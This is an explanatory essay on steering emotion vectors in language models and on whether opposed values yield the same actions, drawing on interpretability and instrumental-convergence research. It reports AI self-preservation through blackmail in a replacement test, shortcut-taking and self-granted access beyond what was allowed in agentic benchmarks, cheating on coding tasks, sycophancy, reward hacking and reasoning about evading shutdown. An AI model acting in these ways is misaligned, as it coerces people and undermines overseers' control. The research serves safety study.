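Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. In Claude, joy and sadness have a negative similarity. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, reports −0.80 for its most strongly opposed pair, "disturbed" and "smug". Subtracting one unit of "disturbed" therefore moves the activations 0.8 units towards "smug" and 0.6 units at right angles to it. None of the 171 emotions has an exact opposite on the list, so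 subtracting one is never equivalent to adding another.

Anthropic also looked for the axes along which the vectors differ most. The main axis accounts for 26% of the variation and roughly matches valence, running from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and roughly matches arousal, or intensity, running from serene and reflective emotions to angry or playful ones. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on these axes correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. In Gemma, valence is again the main axis, but the second separates spite from tranquillity and doesn't clearly match arousal.

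Love and hostility therefore differ in more than valence. Fear also has negative valence, so designers who pushed Ana's robot toward the negative end of the valence axis to make it less loving could make it frightened instead of hostile.

### What the vectors detect

The vectors respond to situations as well as emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number in the message changed. A high reading on the "loving" vector doesn't mean that the user wrote something loving, because that vector became more active just before Claude's reply in every test where the user's feelings called for a different response, including one where the user complained that Claude's last answer was useless.

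*World Properties without World Models* (2026) disputes how much such detection shows. The stories could not name their emotion, but a story about a desperate man who has lost his job and his wife still contains many words that often appear near "desperate". The paper averaged fixed vectors for each story's words, ignoring word order and context, and these averages could also be used to identify emotions in stories on new topics. Using vectors for the emotion words alone gave most of the accuracy, though directions computed from stories were reliably better.

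Anthropic had expected a simple model of word meanings to produce similar axes. The painkiller test is harder to explain this way, because the words hardly change. Steering instead tests whether a direction affects what the model does.

### Blissful and hostile activities

To test the effect on preferences, the researchers converted Claude's choices between pairs drawn from 64 activities into Elo scores. Elo, a rating system from chess, uses the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, so a lead of 400 points usually means about a 91% chance of winning.

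The activity "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

The researchers then tested 35 emotion vectors, adding each at the same strength while Claude processed the descriptions of half the activities and leaving the other half alone. On average, "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time over some alternative would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". The size of each emotion's effect closely followed its original correlation with preference (*r* = 0.85).

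This gives limited support to the assumption about sign and size. The "hostile" vector made the activities it was applied to less attractive, which is different from making Claude want to do hostile things. It also left large preferences in place. A 303-point drop would lower the score for being trusted with something important from 2,465 to 2,162, still far above the score for formatting tables. The scores also come from stated choices between two labelled options, and Zhou and Ackerman found that such preferences had no measurable effect on how well models worked.

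### More emotion without more of the behaviour

Anthropic also steered an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test of blackmail. The model played an email assistant that learned it would soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22% of cases. Adding the "desperate" direction raised this rate, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it.

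Adding a moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. A researcher who measured only blackmail could mistakenly conclude that extreme anger had made the model safer. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, which suggests that nervousness, though unpleasant, had held the model back.

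Adding and subtracting affection both caused problems. The study linked positive vectors such as "loving", "happy" and "calm" to sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Suppressing these vectors reduced the sycophancy but made the model harsher. If the robot's designers add "loving", it might agree with Ana that her sister is entirely to blame for the quarrel. Subtracting "loving" might make the robot blame Ana so bluntly that she stops asking.

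The tone of the text can also be misleading. In programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly, subtracting the "calm" direction led to more cheating, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes still looked composed and methodical.

The replication on Gemma is weaker evidence. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 82% with added calm, 89% with added desperation and 91% with calm subtracted. These differences are in the expected directions, but with 100 trials per condition even the gap between 82% and 91% could be due to chance.

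Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering strength more systematically, using 50 behaviours in a small Llama model and strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the target behaviour usually became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. One likely reason is that each layer rescales the activations before using them, so a very large vector leaves the prompt with little influence. Strengthening a "love" vector may first make the text more affectionate but less coherent, and eventually make it less affectionate too.

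Steering also worked better for some kinds of behaviour than others. For personality traits, it scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly better than the 87.9 for a written instruction to adopt the trait. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for an instruction. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge, so it might make the robot warmer but wouldn't give it information about what Ana's sister did.

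### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can raise the average warmth of replies even when it makes many of them colder. If it makes seven of ten replies to Ana warmer by 2 points and the other three colder by 3, the average still rises by 0.5.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. For 250 questions in each set, they subtracted the activations for the second answer from those for the first, then averaged the differences. They added the resulting vector to Llama 2's activations on 500 other questions and checked whether the desired answer became more likely relative to the other.

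All seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that worked on average, but with each of them, the answers to between 29% and 43% of the questions moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual sets of questions, so the behaviour mattered more than how the prompts were written. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet performed about equally well. Speaking of *the* direction for a value is therefore misleading.

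Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the vector, with a large gap between their averages compared with the spread within each kind. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that the method is too simple for many behaviours because a straight line fits them poorly. A steering vector adds the same shift to every input. But a more loving reply to Ana's grief might be gentler, while a more loving reply to her plan to stop taking her heart pills might be firmer. A shift towards gentleness would then improve only the first reply.

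Bas and Novak found no such link between separation and success across their 50 behaviours. The correlation was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two results may be compatible, because Bas and Novak measured the gap between groups of examples without comparing it with the spread within each group. Two groups with a gap of 4 and a spread of 4 overlap heavily, while two with a gap of 2 and a spread of 0.5 hardly overlap at all. Bas and Novak also scored written replies instead of multiple-choice answers, and they describe their measure inconsistently, once as a gap in activations and once as a gap in trait scores. For now, good separation is an encouraging sign, but the vector still has to be tested directly.

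### Directions with the wrong sign

A direction that separates the examples almost perfectly can still have the opposite effect when added. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such directions in attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. With one vector in a Qwen model, a random wealth-seeking answer scored above a random other answer 97% of the time, but the model's answers became less wealth-seeking as they added more of the vector.

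A thermostat is similar. Its sensor reads high in a warm room, but warming the sensor with a candle switches off the heating and cools the room. The comparison illustrates how something that detects a property well can be a poor way to control it, though nobody has shown that language models contain anything like a thermostat for wealth-seeking or love.

Torop and colleagues collected 45 inverted vectors from three models and five concepts, including truthfulness and refusal. They were searching for such vectors, so the number doesn't show how common inverted vectors are. They also found that they could recognise an inverted vector before the model writes anything, because adding it makes later heads respond as if the concept were absent rather than present. This test classified 82% of ordinary and inverted vectors correctly. When they used it to decide which signs to flip in a standard method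 that steers many heads at once, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. They present the pattern in later heads as a symptom of inversion, and the cause remains unknown.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found inversion in vectors for whole layers. They tested three models on four tasks. The standard vector had the wrong sign at most layers on three of the tasks, though not every model was affected on every task. Those three tasks were disagreeing honestly with users' misconceptions, replying respectfully to provocation and refusing harmful requests. The fourth task, positive sentiment, is the closest to love and did not show this pattern.

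They blame a small part of each vector, which lies along directions they call sharp. A tiny change in the activations along these directions causes large and erratic changes in behaviour. Sharp directions pick up surface features of the examples, such as wording and format. If these features are correlated with the opposite of the intended behaviour, they can reverse the vector's effect. The sharp part makes up only 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length, so removing it shortens the vector by less than 3%. In a Llama model, however, it accounted for almost all of the vector's effect on next-token probabilities.

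Removing the sharp part improved the model's written replies in all 25 tests. Without steering, the Qwen model refused 78% of harmful requests. The standard vector, meant to increase refusals, cut this to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. Flipping the sign of the standard vector worked less well than cleaning it, because the flipped vector still contained the sharp part. At one layer, the flipped vector produced 68% refusals, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector.

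The refusal rates are better evidence of inversion than the layer-by-layer signs, which Azizi and colleagues measured from the first token of the reply. They counted "I" as the start of a refusal, but "I can help with that" also starts with "I". Flipping signs worked well as a repair for Torop and colleagues, who flipped only the heads that their test picked out. Azizi and colleagues instead flipped a whole layer's vector, which reverses its useful and harmful parts together.

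### Testing a "loving" vector

Before adding a "loving" vector to Ana's robot, its designers should try several strengths with both signs and compare each reply with the unsteered reply to the same prompt. Suppose they get these results, with warmth scored from 0 to 10:

| Strength | Average warmth | Replies colder than unsteered | Replies that still address what Ana asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3.8 | 75% | 70% |
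| −2 | 5.3 | 40% | 93% |
| 0 | 5.0 | – | 98% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 15% | 95% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 35% | 78% |
| 8 | 2.9 | 80% | 20% |

A strength of 4 gives the highest average, but it makes a third of the replies colder and many of them irrelevant, so 2 is the better choice. Subtracting "love" at a strength of −2 also made the average reply slightly warmer, so almost any small disturbance might have that effect. The designers can test this by adding a random vector of the same length, as Azizi and colleagues did.

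They should then read the 15% of replies that became colder at a strength of 2. If most of these are about Ana's health, they could switch the vector off when she mentions it. They should choose the strength with one set of prompts and confirm it with another. If they change the layer or the language model, they should repeat the whole test.

The test also needs to measure more than warmth of tone. Since "loving" was associated with sycophancy in Claude, the test should include prompts where the kind reply is to disagree, such as one in which Ana plans to lend her savings to a man who called her yesterday.

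## When opposed values lead to the same action

Designers who test a value with both a positive and a negative sign usually expect opposite behaviour. They are certainly right when two robots face the same single choice and each act's utility for the second is the negative of its utility for the first. The same act can then be best for both only if all the acts are equally good.

Let *E*(*a*) be the expected utility of act *a* for the first robot, so −*E*(*a*) is its expected utility for the second.

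1. If *a* is best for the first robot, then *E*(*a*) ≥ *E*(*b*) for every available act *b*.
2. If *a* is also best for the second, then −*E*(*a*) ≥ −*E*(*b*), which means *E*(*a*) ≤ *E*(*b*), so *E*(*a*) = *E*(*b*) for every *b*.

For example, if one robot likes Ana's laughter best and her crying least, a robot with the opposite values likes her crying best, and neither likes her dozing best. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves a related result in a draft on whether different goals call for the same means. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second.

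The proof assumes that the robots make a single choice, that one robot's utilities are the complete reverse of the other's, and that each picks its best action from the same options. If Ana's friend and her enemy do the same thing and neither is indifferent, at least one of these assumptions is false.

### Finding Ana before helping or harming her

Suppose Ana has gone out, and a robot must find her before it can affect her. Once it has found her, it can raise or lower her welfare by 10. Its utility is *w* times the change in her welfare, minus 1 if it searches for her.

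| Plan | Friend (*w* = 1) | Enemy (*w* = −1) | Indifferent (*w* = 0) | Friend's whole utility reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find her and do nothing | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Find her and help | 9 | −11 | −1 | −9 |
| Find her and harm her | −11 | 9 | −1 | 11 |

The friend and the enemy both search, while the indifferent robot stays home. The last column reverses both the cost and the value, so the proof applies to it. No complete plan is best in both that column and the friend's, but the best plans for the two columns begin with the same step.

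A robot gains 10|*w*| by helping Ana if its weight *w* is positive, or by harming her if *w* is negative, so searching is worth 10|*w*| − 1 in both cases. It searches if its weight is above 0.1 or below −0.1. The size of the weight therefore determines whether the robot searches, and the sign determines whether it then helps or harms her. Someone who saw only the search would know that the robot cared about Ana's welfare, but not whether it wished her well. At the shared charging point, by contrast, small weights of either sign produced the same act.

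Whether a friend and an enemy act alike also depends on what they can do once they reach Ana. If the robot could lower her welfare by 30 but raise it by only 10, searching would be worth 0.5 with a weight of −0.05 and −0.5 with a weight of +0.05, so the mild enemy would search but the mild friend wouldn't. If the robot couldn't harm her, no enemy would search.

A friend and an enemy may also both start by gathering information. Suppose one of two songs lifts Ana's mood by 4 and the other lowers it by 4, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Playing either is worth 0 on average. If the robot asks her daughter first, a friend can play the song Ana likes and an enemy the one she can't stand, so the answer is worth 4|*w*| to both. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, relates such cases to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes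 an expected-utility maximizer worse off, since the agent can always ignore what it has learned.

If designers reward a useful first step directly, a robot can get stuck on it. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained with a learned reward to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to cross a ladder to reach a key and finish the level, but the reward model gave it points at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. If Ana's robot earned 20 points every time it found her, it might spend the whole evening losing her and finding her again, whether its weight on her welfare was 1 or −1.

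### Means that suit many goals

A robot needs a charged battery whether its goal is to comfort Ana or to torment her. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used similar reasoning to argue that even AI systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to show certain tendencies, such as improving themselves, unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

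Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). He also argued that some means help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them (the instrumental convergence thesis). These means include survival, better reasoning, better technology, more resources and keeping one's present goals.

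A robot that cares about Ana has a reason to stop anyone from reversing the weight it gives her happiness, because a hostile robot would make her miserable. A hostile robot has the same kind of reason to stop anyone from making it kind. If both can foresee the change, a technician who comes to change the weight may meet the same resistance from either robot.

### Counting the goals that avoid shutdown

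Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument as a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose a robot can let itself be shut down, or go into the living room and stay by the armchair or the window. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes wherever the final reward is highest. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and the robot avoids shutdown in the other four.

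In the theorem, the claim about "most" reward functions is based on counting every way to rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, under the theorem's conditions, at least as many of these arrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the choice with fewer.

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent follows an optimal policy.
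- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. After swapping the labels of some states, everything the agent could do on one side must be possible on the other.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, and shutdown is a state it can never leave.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the best result an agent can get from there, averaged over many goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot can expect 1/2 from shutdown and 2/3 from the better of its two places in the living room. Likewise, in the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

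However, swapping rewards between states differs from reversing their signs. Reversal makes the best state the worst, so the robot's six reward arrangements form three opposed pairs. In two pairs, shutdown is best for one robot and worst for the other, so only the second avoids it. In the third pair, shutdown has the middle reward, so both robots avoid it.

A robot with a random goal and a robot with the opposite goal are more likely to both do best by staying switched on when they have more alternatives to shutdown. This happens whenever shutdown is neither the best nor the worst option. If there are *n* alternatives and every order of the rewards is equally likely, the chance of this is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is one third for two alternatives, 80% for nine and 98% for ninety-nine.

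### When more power suits every goal

Tarsney gives conditions under which agents with opposed goals are guaranteed to agree. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. Suppose Ana's evening will be cheerful, calm or tearful, each with probability 1/3, and a key to her flat would let a robot move a probability of 0.1 from any mood to any other. A friendly robot that assigns these moods utilities of 10, 5 and 0 would use the key to move 0.1 from tearful to cheerful, gaining 0.1 × 10 = 1. A hostile robot with utilities of 0, 5 and 10 would do the reverse and also gain 1. Each would give up almost 1 point of utility to get the key.

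Tarsney proves that every expected-utility maximizer prefers an option that widens the possibilities in every direction like this, unless the agent gives all outcomes the same utility. He regards an agent with equal utilities as having, in effect, no goals. The robot with zero weight on Ana's welfare gives all her moods the same utility, so it would pay nothing for the key.

Few real options expand an agent's possibilities in every direction. Suppose Ana has four possible moods, and a robot can have one of two devices. The first lets the robot rule out one mood, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one mood to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. A friendly robot that cares only about keeping Ana from being tearful prefers the first device, because it can rule out tears. A hostile robot that cares only about making her tearful prefers the second,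 which gives a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. The two robots have exactly opposite utilities and want different kinds of power. Tarsney uses a choice of this form to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

### From useful to likely

An agent might not pursue a means even when it would help with a goal. Gallow remarks that a billion dollars would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, if searching for Ana took away 12 points instead of 1, the friend and the enemy would both stay at home, even though finding her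 would be useful to them.

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent's desires might be as good as random, and asks what rationality alone would then make it likely to do. He finds tendencies to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later, but no general tendency to seek survival or resources. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that the agent would seek survival, because a surviving agent could usually produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. He admits this is an idealisation. For instance, an idle robot still takes up space in Ana's kitchen, so a robot that wanted the kitchen empty would have to leave.

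Thorstad objects to the method of counting states. Suppose the designers replace shutdown with a sealed "Dreamland" where the robot can count sheep, goats or cows for ever. Dreamland now has three final states and the living room has two, so Dreamland contains the best state in three fifths of all arrangements of reward, and most reward functions favour harmless dreaming. If a sensible robot would value all the dreams alike, as someone could reply, then the number of states is a poor guide to what a robot will want, and the result about shutdown loses much of its support.

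He also doubts that a trained agent could easily have had swapped values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he argues that it is no accident the numbers aren't reversed. Turner and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Their theorem covers only optimal policies, although Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

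These objections are strong against predictions about agents with unknown goals. They matter less for the search for Ana, where the calculation uses two known goals and doesn't count anything. A typing error can also reverse a value that careful training would never have reversed, as happened with GPT-2.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models take such steps. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks on a computer. In one task, a team was about to run out of money for cloud computing. The official solution was to scale down its services and ask for an extension, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times.

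The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. The comparisons between versions are more informative than the total:

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| The official solution no longer works | +15.7 points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| The permitted shortcut becomes useless | −7.6 points |
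| Success becomes critical | 0.0 points |

The third comparison kept permission the same and changed only whether the shortcut was useful. When it wasn't, the rate at which models took it fell from about 8% to about 0.5%, which is good evidence that they took it partly because it helped. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied the situation, not the final goal, and they accept that such evidence doesn't establish that different goals lead to the same means.

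In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models manage a Linux computer and looked for steps the job didn't require. For example, a model asked to set up remote login might also give itself permanent access. Across 2,800 tasks, each model's estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%, after corrections based on human labels. When the researchers explicitly prompted for power-seeking, their method detected it every time, so the low rates probably aren't due to an insensitive test.

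More training with rewards doesn't steadily increase this behaviour either. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in training. The share of answers with reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour was 25.0% after training on written examples and 38.2% after training on preferences. It peaked at 46.1% early in training with automatically checked rewards and ended at 11.8%. The peak is uncertain because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that point. The study tested only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show what the model would do.

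Self-preservation is especially hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favoured themselves over a replacement mainly when the replacement was only slightly better. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), concludes that existing experiments can't distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler reactions to dramatic scenarios.

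### Rules, weakness and payment

Friends and enemies can also act alike when another incentive outweighs the enemy's ill will. Suppose a paid carer earns 3 points for giving Ana a medicine that improves her welfare by 10. Giving it is worth 3 + 2 = 5 to a carer who puts a weight of 0.2 on her welfare, and still worth 3 − 2 = 1 to one whose weight is −0.2. Only a carer with a weight below −0.3 would withhold it. The payment prevents mild ill will from doing harm only while it continues. Similarly, an enemy who expects punishment may be kind until the supervisor leaves.

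A rule can make the robot act the same way whatever the weight. If the robot's software blocks every command to leave the kitchen, the robot stays there whether the weight is 1, 0 or −1. A broken wheel would also keep it there. In either case, we can't infer the robot's attitude to Ana from the fact that it stays.

How an agent chooses also matters. The hostile Tom, for example, always picked the act he liked least. To infer a value from an act, an observer therefore needs to know what else the agent could have done, what it would have gained or lost, and how it chooses.

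### Anger, reward and punishment in people

In people, too, whether a feeling is positive or negative doesn't determine whether they approach or avoid its cause. Anger is the main example, because it feels bad but often makes people move towards whatever angered them. Most theories before the 1990s nevertheless linked all negative emotions to avoidance, according to *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion*.

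The psychologists Charles Carver and Eddie Harmon-Jones proposed a model with two dimensions, which *Syllogisms delivered in an angry voice lead to improved performance* summarises. One is whether a person is trying to approach something or avoid it, and the other is whether this is going well or badly. Joy arises when approach is going well, anger when approach is going badly, and fear when avoidance is going badly. In this model, a man who bangs angrily on his landlord's door and a man who runs to meet his daughter are both approaching, although their feelings have opposite signs.

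*Can action tendencies be counteracted by inducing incompatible emotions?* reports an experiment in which researchers made people anxious and then made some of them angry. The impulse to approach a threat rose more in the angry group than in a control group on two measures, by 0.59 and 0.88 standard deviations. The groups didn't differ on verbal measures of the same impulse, and anger didn't reduce the impulse to avoid the threat.

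Brain studies point the same way, but less firmly. In a study of 42 women, Harmon-Jones found more activity in the left frontal part of the brain, which he associates with approach, in those he had made angry. In 26 adolescents, anger and this activity shared 24% of their variation. *Determination of hemispheric emotional valence in individual subjects* objects that this leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Researchers cited in *Issues in localization of brain function* argue that anger also involves avoidance and that some people enjoy it, so it may not be a clear case of a negative feeling that leads to approach.

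*Independent and Collaborative Contributions of the Cerebral Hemispheres to Emotional Processing* points out that an angry person may approach someone to attack them or to make a show of being kind to them. In political advertising, *Emotional Campaigning in Politics* links support for the same candidate to both anger and the warm feeling of being moved.

People can also take the same action to gain a reward or to avoid a punishment, but they don't learn it equally well in both cases. In a common experiment, they see one of four pictures and must either press a button or hold still. For two pictures, the right response usually wins money. For the other two, it usually prevents a loss. *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* describes a version with 240 trials, in which the right response gets the better result 80% of the time and the wrong response gets it 20% of the time.

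Suppose the stake is 1 point and pressing is correct. When the agent can win the point, pressing is worth 0.8 on average and holding still is worth 0.2. When it can lose the point, pressing is worth −0.2 and holding still is worth −0.8. Both values are 1 lower in the second case, so an agent that maximized expected reward would press in both cases and gain 0.6 more than by holding still.

People associate acting with reward and holding still with punishment, as Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues found in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (2012). They therefore find it harder to hold still for a reward or to act to avoid a punishment. In a later study with money and painful shocks, *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning during Pain Avoidance*, participants were right 81.1% of the time when they had to press to win money, but only 65.1% when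 they had to hold still to win it. Accuracy in the two shock conditions fell in between, so the gap between pressing and holding still was larger for money than for shocks.

*Action Interpretation Determines the Effects of Go/No-Go and Approach/Avoidance Actions* found a similar pattern with pictures of food. People pressed faster when pressing moved them towards the food, and were more accurate at not pressing when not pressing moved them away.

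Like Tom's forgotten pills, this bias can mislead a robot that infers values from behaviour. If Ana often fails to press an alarm that would prevent a fall, the robot may assign too low a number to her safety.

### A reversal test for an encoded value

Designers can find out what a number for love does by reversing it and comparing the results. They should do this in a simulation, with a simulated Ana, and change one thing at a time, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with their office tasks.

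1. Separate the value from the rest of the objective. Reverse only the value, and leave costs, rules and the KL penalty as they were.
2. Calculate the best policy again, or train again from the same starting model, since a trained robot no longer receives rewards.
3. Do the same with a weight of zero. Repeat the training several times for every weight, because two runs with the same weight can also differ.
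4. Compare the robots' first acts, and then compare what has happened to Ana by the end.

Suppose the designers test three robots with weights of 1, 0 and −1 on her welfare:

| Robot | First act at 1, 0 and −1 | Change in Ana's welfare at 1, 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Search, stay, search | +10, 0, −10 |
| Software blocks leaving home | Stay, stay, stay | 0, 0, 0 |
| 20 points each time it finds her | Search, search, search | 0, 0, 0 |

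The first robot's value works as intended. Its first act is the same at 1 and −1, but the zero case shows that it searches because of Ana, and the outcomes show whether the weight is positive or negative. Designers who compared only the first acts at 1 and −1 might have concluded that the weight did nothing. The other two robots behave the same at every weight, the second because of the rule and the third because it spends all its time collecting points for finding Ana.

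The designers should also test weights of several sizes, since this robot would stay at home at either 0.05 or −0.05. If the value comes from a reward model, they should read what the reversed robot says, because a low-scoring reply may be a fragment of code rather than an unkind remark. They should then remove each rule in the simulation and repeat the test. If the second robot then harms Ana at its intended weight of 1, the sign in its file is wrong, and only the block on leaving home has been protecting her.
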